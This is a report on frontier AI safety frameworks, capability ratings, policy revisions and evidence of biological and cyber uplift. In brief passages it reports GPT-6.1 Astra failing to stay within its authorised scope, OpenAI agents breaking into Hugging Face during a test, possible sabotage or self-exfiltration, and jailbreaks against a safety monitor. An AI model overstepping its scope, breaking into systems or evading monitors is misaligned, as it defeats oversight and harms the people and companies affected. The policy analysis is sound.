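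Anthropic's policy required the higher standard, ASL-3, for any model that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic presented its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, but it could not have released the model under ASL-2 until it had finished its assessment. ASL-3 let it release the model immediately, though this required some extra computing and meant that some questions were wrongly blocked.

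### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to that level, and the company reasoned that a series of seemingly minor improvements could push a model over the threshold.

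The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. But on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

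OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that people could use for good or ill. With training alone, the model responded safely to about 88% of difficult prompts written by specialists. For the rest, OpenAI relied on a system that monitored all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flagged anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether it was safe to show the user. OpenAI could also ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It was preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence.

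*Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the High rating as the kind of precaution that other developers should copy. OpenAI soon used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing every test without proving the point

OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, below High in cybersecurity but expected its models' cybersecurity abilities to keep growing rapidly. It also placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High. The next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

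OpenAI studied cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. It has a test for each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three. The model improved most clearly in attacks on simulated networks, passing 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor passed 8. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

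The improvement in consistency was much smaller. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but on the test associated with consistency, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

OpenAI gave the model the High rating because it could no longer rule out that level of capability, but it did not claim that the results proved it. It regards good scores on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the rating, partly because its simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target. The model also failed every challenge in a separate set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, a security company.

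This time the rating did limit the release. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, but OpenAI delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model's work on a large scale. Users who often needed the model's riskier abilities had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* presents this scheme as a way to help defenders without giving attackers the same help. OpenAI also recorded suspicious behaviour by each account and sent some risky requests to a less capable model.

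Testers found holes in these safeguards. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor on slightly earlier models and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 89% of the answers it should have, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were a problem. OpenAI concluded that these problems should not stop the release. It promised to fix the gaps and relied on its other safeguards to catch people who got past the monitor.

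OpenAI also monitored its employees' use of the model but acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm. It argued that its framework did not yet require more, because the relevant rule was meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the rule's wording was ambiguous.

### Claude Opus 4.6: the doubt goes the other way

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 the same month but reached the opposite formal conclusion. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain in writing how it had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

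METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the work the model was supposed to automate, which few outsiders do, but 16 is a small sample, and they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

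In addition to the survey, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, written to the standard that the threshold would require. For Opus 4.6, it concluded that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, but it did not declare the threshold crossed and released the model with its existing ASL-3 protections.

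In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that release under ASL-3 was correct but that Anthropic's system for deciding such questions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse. A decision can be right even if the evidence behind it is poor, but outsiders then have little reason to trust the next decision.

### Why precautionary ratings became common

One reason is that the tests are much better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous. A developer has good grounds for placing a model below the threshold if it cannot fix a failed laboratory procedure or break into a simulated network. But a model that can do these things may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon or to break into a well-defended company's network, so often its developer can say only that it cannot rule out these dangers.

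Gathering better evidence takes time, and developers release new models every few months. Anthropic noted that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. A policy can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

A precautionary rating is also fairly easy for a company to accept. ASL-3 and High require safeguards but allow the company to sell the model, so it can apply the safeguards without settling whether the model has reached the tier. If those tiers had prohibited release, the companies would probably have tried much harder to settle that question, and would have had a strong incentive to settle it in their own favour. But the case of Opus 4.6 shows that doubt doesn't automatically lead to the higher tier.

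Applying safeguards before confirming that a model has reached a tier is sensible, because applying them too early usually does much less harm than applying them too late. But this practice makes the ratings harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) took ChatGPT agent's High rating to mean that the model could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that it could. The companies sometimes omit the qualification themselves. Goldman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not be certain of this.

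### Claude Mythos Preview: a restriction without a tier

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model more firmly than in any of these cases. It decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the group included Amazon Web Services and was to strengthen existing software against such models. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, and published its first system card for a model it wasn't selling.

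The cyber evidence was more direct for Mythos Preview than for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. *Overview* attributes the restriction to these abilities, not to any requirement of Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's framework could hardly have required it, since the rewrite two months earlier had left cybersecurity out of the thresholds. The framework did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a capable new model changed the company's assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic was late with that discussion.

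The decision shows that a developer can give up sales of its best model even when no rule requires it. However, because the restriction was not tied to a threshold, there was no public standard for lifting it. Under OpenAI's framework, outsiders could at least have asked whether the safeguards for High or Critical were in place, but with Mythos Preview they had to wait for Anthropic to decide that general access was safe enough. Anthropic said only that it would use what it had learned from the model when releasing future ones.

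### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5: tiers declared outright

OpenAI's first Critical rating also began as a precaution. In early August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it rated the model Critical without that qualification, a much stronger claim than it had made about GPT-5.3-Codex.

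The Critical level also covers development. While the rating was still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also suspended some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The rating probably wasn't the only reason, because OpenAI was also tightening its controls after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

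The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI therefore restricted the release considerably, but still released a model that had reached the highest level in its framework.

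Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, had less effect. The company judged that the model had reached its lower chemical and biological threshold, which covers known weapons, so it kept the ASL-3 protections it had first introduced for Opus 4. By then, the lower threshold no longer distinguished much between top models.

The higher threshold, for novel weapons, would have required Anthropic to extend those protections to more uses of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits this threshold to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. To reach it, a model would have to replace specialists who may number only in the hundreds, which is a very different ability from helping with a known weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 did not reach this threshold.

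### GPT-6.1 Astra: how a model behaves

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, reportedly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

On that account, the framework's levels were not the reason for the decision. High and Critical describe what a model can do, not whether it tends to respect the limits of its task. The Critical level also can't explain the decision by itself, since OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra at that level only weeks earlier.

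The levels may still have mattered indirectly. A model that oversteps its instructions becomes a serious danger if it can also break into well-protected systems. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had warned that strong cyber abilities could help a model sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems if it had a tendency to try. In the same document, the testing organisation Apollo Research noted that growing abilities may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. This seems to have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being too weak to cause serious trouble, so it needed the model to behave reliably, which the model failed to do in tests.

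### November 2026: a threshold met in advance

Anthropic made the newest declaration in a November filing on automated research, and it doesn't depend on the abilities of any existing model. Anthropic's policy allows it to declare the threshold met if it either observes the required acceleration or expects it. The declaration is therefore compatible with the system card of the day before, which had placed the newest model below the threshold.

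An early declaration gives the company time to prepare, one of the frameworks' original purposes. Under version 3.4 of the policy, however, reaching the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model. The policy recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit Anthropic to them.

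## Do the frameworks bind the companies that write them?

The frameworks bind the companies only loosely. A developer writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text when a rule gets in the way. Some US states now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still decide most of what they commit to. Anthropic's record is the best test of how firmly companies keep to their commitments, because the company publishes a log of changes to its framework and has admitted to falling short of its own rules.

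### Missed rules and a changed footnote

In October 2024, a year into its policy, Anthropic reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, since none of its models at the time needed more than ASL-2.

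Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by keeping track of such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about autonomy tests, and dropped the sixfold margin. These changes may well have been improvements. Anthropic found that the shorter interval made its teams test often when they could have tested more thoroughly. Still, a company that can relax a rule after failing to meet it is under much less pressure to comply than one that must answer to someone else.

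The same revision loosened a more important rule. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which calls only for more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability justified those safeguards. But the revision also made the policy stricter in some ways, adding a threshold for AI research and more internal review.

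Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, is harder to judge. It changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

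Anthropic argued that the weapons danger behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using the model without its filters, and that a universal jailbreak seemed a likelier route to that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. It also argued that the danger from automated research was mostly that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stolen weights. The argument is decent, but it would have been just as good seven months earlier, when Anthropic last revised the list of attackers. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique posted on the day the press learned that Opus 4 would trigger ASL-3, shows how the company's revisions looked to some outsiders.

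In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, writes that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant (Karnofsky, 2026). Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. He thinks Anthropic probably met the less strict reading even without its limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If he is right, Anthropic could have met the stricter reading only by delaying the model. It instead clarified the rule in favour of the less strict reading.

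### The end of the promise to hold back

These changes were minor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

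Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one company pauses alone. Anthropic added that the company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research. A pause could therefore make the world less safe, even though it removes the risk from that company's models.

Whether a pause would raise the total risk depends on how much it increases the risk from competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless competitor's add 3, for a total of 4. If the careful company pauses, its own point disappears, but the competitor may pick up its customers, investors and researchers and move faster. The pause raises the total risk if the competitor's contribution grows to 5 points, but lowers it if the contribution grows only to 3.5. Anthropic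 offers no estimate of this effect and says the situation "has not yet arisen".

The rewrite had other causes too. Anthropic had a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act because of the doubt behind the precautionary ratings, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial of the biological risk, but the result was ambiguous. The safeguards for the higher levels also looked unachievable. RAND, whose security scale Anthropic uses, describes the top level of that scale as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

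Karnofsky also gives a reason to worry about strict rules. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, which would have meant a pause or a severe slowdown under the old policy. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But Anthropic was assessing itself and would have suffered from an unfavorable finding, so a stricter penalty could easily have made the assessment less honest.

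A pause might, however, persuade others to take the danger seriously. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal and could have helped solve the collective action problem. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate. He thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

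The announcement came while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connects the two in its headline. The timing suggests a link, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

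### Did the promise ever restrain anyone?

Critics reply that the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and that if Anthropic drops it once competition makes it hard to keep, it never restrained anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He is glad that Anthropic admitted in advance that it would not keep the promise, but he still counts it as broken because people had relied on it.

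Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the company's safety policy set "very clear" conditions for a pause and that anyone who missed them could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when it has good reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had considered the policy empty from the start.

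The promise had always had an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and lobbied the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer starts with strict safeguards that it can lower if others are careless, but with more modest ones that it raises if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

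The record on ASL-3 suggests that the promise had some effect. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and customers complained when the filters blocked harmless questions. Karnofsky has a stake in how people see the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as a comment under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* points out. But his claim is more believable because it credits a policy he wanted to replace. The threat of a pause seems to have led Anthropic to build safeguards that were difficult but achievable. There is no evidence that it would have stopped the company if the safeguards had been out of reach, and Anthropic removed the threat before that situation arose.

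Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to accept it. They see three options that Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, which would have meant falling behind; keep the promise and use the exit, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small; or drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the third because they think honest limits are better than commitments a company won't keep. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

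That seems right, but being honest about a weak commitment doesn't make it stronger. Williams and Freund themselves worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. They argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Chris Painter of METR liked the published risk reports but, according to Engadget, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows in steps too small to set off an alarm.

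Anthropic later paused some training without being required to, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September. In April, the company had added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The pause counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would go ahead whatever happened. However, whether to pause and when to resume were entirely the company's decisions. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at serious cost, but a halt to some training probably doesn't meet that test.

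### What competitors have to do with it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy retained some promises that depend on other companies. These promises cover three situations and remain in the current policy as Appendix A. In them, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay models? |
|---|---|---|---|
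| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, if necessary, until it has caught up with them |
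| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic used this situation to justify the rewrite, and it is arguably the most likely one. In that case, Anthropic might have to copy a good safeguard from another developer, but nothing in the appendix requires it to delay a model.

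Uncertainty also favours Anthropic. Its promises to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. Karnofsky considered requiring Anthropic to pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were careful. He rejected this rule because it could force the company into a very costly step that nobody thought was a good idea. He regards both the benefits and drawbacks of the appendix as fairly small, and sees it mainly as a statement of intentions.

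OpenAI and Google DeepMind also qualify their commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which do little good unless others adopt them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

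OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these because it applies only after a competitor's release, which outsiders can see, and then requires a public admission. Google DeepMind could fall short of its recommended safeguards without announcing it. Anthropic's old clause resembled OpenAI's but could apply before a competitor had released anything. Under its new policy, Anthropic needs no such clause for its most demanding safeguards because it no longer commits to them unilaterally.

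### The checks that remain

Anthropic's policy no longer includes the promise to pause, so it relies on people inside and outside the company to notice bad decisions and object. The board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change to the policy, so the Trust cannot veto a weaker version. The first trustees, who served one-year terms and elected their own successors, included Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credits with the idea of such policies. Mowshowitz would rather have the Trust than not, but has little confidence in it because of its membership and the company's past behaviour.

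In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. It also formalised the Trust's regular briefings. These powers would be a real check if the Trust used them against management's wishes.

Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including unfounded ones. The company must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. It may also tell the public, but does not have to. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against people who report, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep former employees from raising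 safety concerns.

These channels are useful only if the company has rules it can break. An employee can report that a Risk Report is late or that the company ignored a procedure. Reporting that a safety argument is too weak is much harder, because the policy lets the chief executive and the officer decide whether the argument is adequate. The annual outside review of compliance has the same limit, since it checks whether the company followed procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

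The Risk Reports cover more of the substance. In them, Anthropic must say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to those models, it must also compare its safeguards with those of the other companies and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Each report must explain noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the last one. Karnofsky saw an earlier report influence his colleagues. Those who wanted to alter a filter would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

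Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report fits this description. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, by which time the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision.

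Karnofsky admits that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower. He explains that an unreasonable reviewer could do great damage, because Anthropic could not easily defend itself in public without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could be major donors to that community's nonprofits. Anthropic said it would seek reviews before they were required, and METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows that it did.

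It is hard to say whether review is compulsory now. The rule depends on whether a model has crossed the automated research threshold, and Anthropic based its November declaration on models it only expected to have.

### Grades from outside

Several groups have graded the frameworks, mostly by reading them. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or say which abilities would lead them to pause development.

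SaferAI, a French nonprofit, had published its own ratings that July, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The December study's top scores are similar, but they provide less confirmation than independent ratings would, because people from SaferAI also carried out that study.

Both exercises grade the text of the policies, so a company could score well with a policy it ignores or badly despite careful habits it never wrote down. They also came before version 3.0, which would presumably lose marks for dropping the pause and gain some for the Risk Reports.

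The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers both companies' written policies and their conduct. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Safety frameworks are one area, and others include the tests companies have run and the information they have shared. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were around a D. These overall grades can't show whether a company kept a particular promise.

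The closest thing to a test of whether the frameworks bind companies is a tracker of the Seoul commitments run by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and the group grades what each has produced. Publishing on time is an undemanding test of conduct, but not every company met it. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, promised a revised version within three months and didn't publish it until August.

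In the Seoul text, the signatories also made a stricter promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it. Version 3.0 and the escape clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are difficult to reconcile with that promise.

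## How well does the evidence support comparing AI with weapons?

When people compare an AI model with a weapon, they can mean that the model is itself a weapon, that it helps people make weapons, or that governments should control it as they control weapons. These claims need different evidence, but people can easily confuse them, for example by using a model's high score on a virology test to argue about who may own a copy of the model.

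Evidence that a model is itself a weapon would have to include cases in which it did serious damage with little human skill or direction. No such case is known in biology. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained the materials or released a pathogen by itself. The claim is more plausible in cybersecurity, where software can carry out an attack as well as plan one. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

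To show that a model helps people make weapons, a study has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, on a task close to making a real weapon. Most of the evidence bears on this question, but little of it meets that standard.

The claim about control doesn't follow from either of the others. Many countries restrict the sale of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, because people have made bombs with it, but shops commonly sell kitchen knives even though people kill with them. Justifying weapons-style controls on a model requires showing that they would work on software and prevent more harm than they cause by blocking good uses.

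### Marginal risk

A model can give out dangerous information and still add little danger if people could easily find that information elsewhere. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists. Anterola and colleagues measure it by subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with AI.

How much risk a model adds depends heavily on what counts as already available. Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner with a search engine has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task, and that three companies then release models that raise it to 3%, 4% and 5% in turn. The last model adds three percentage points compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the models already on sale. The first two models also added one point each when they were released, so each company can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they more than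 doubled the chance.

Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing a model with its rivals shows what would change if one company withheld it, while comparing it with a search engine shows what AI as a whole has added. Developers don't always make clear which comparison they mean. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it described uplift as help with serious harm that people could not have received from other sources, which leaves open whether a competitor's model counts as one.

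A low marginal risk isn't always reassuring, either. It can mean that the model is weak, or that the danger was there already.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory, on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

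The researchers had decided beforehand to count how many people completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The results show no sign of an advantage from using models, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the internet group's observed rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

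For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. In the AI group, 69% learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or a substantial benefit. Using the same model, they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison planned in advance.

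Even so, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to one of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

It is unclear how far the trial's result applies to later models and other users. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The participants got four hours of training in using AI, and about 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker would practise more and might already be a trained biologist. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials and combine all the steps, whereas the trial supplied the laboratory and tested the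 steps separately. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What newer models may have changed

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The METR article argues for one about every six months. It describes the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since this trial cost $1.9 million, less than was spent on one leading biology benchmark. For now, the evidence on newer models comes from reanalysis, written tests and the developers themselves.

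*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with researchers from RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the task of joining pieces of DNA. The models had often given wrong advice, which probably explains part of the disappointing result. The original analysis had made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials and only 12 succeeded. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so as many as 41% of those who began with a workable plan succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that the trial's models made.

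This makes the trial a poor guide to present models, but it doesn't show that a new trial would find a large effect. The participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed in the lab anyway. Newer models also still make many mistakes on harder work of the same kind. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of whether models can plan a complete DNA-cloning experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best overall score, 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each task, it left 14 of 50 laboratory plans unsolved. Its errors were rarely gaps in basic knowledge and more often omissions that an experienced biologist would routinely check for. An expert could repair such a plan but a novice probably couldn't, so newer models may help experts sooner than novices.

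Models help beginners much more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of such tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. However, their accuracy was still low. A commentary called *Novice Uplift?* puts the average at about 5% without models and 17% with them, which is also a smaller ratio than 4.16.

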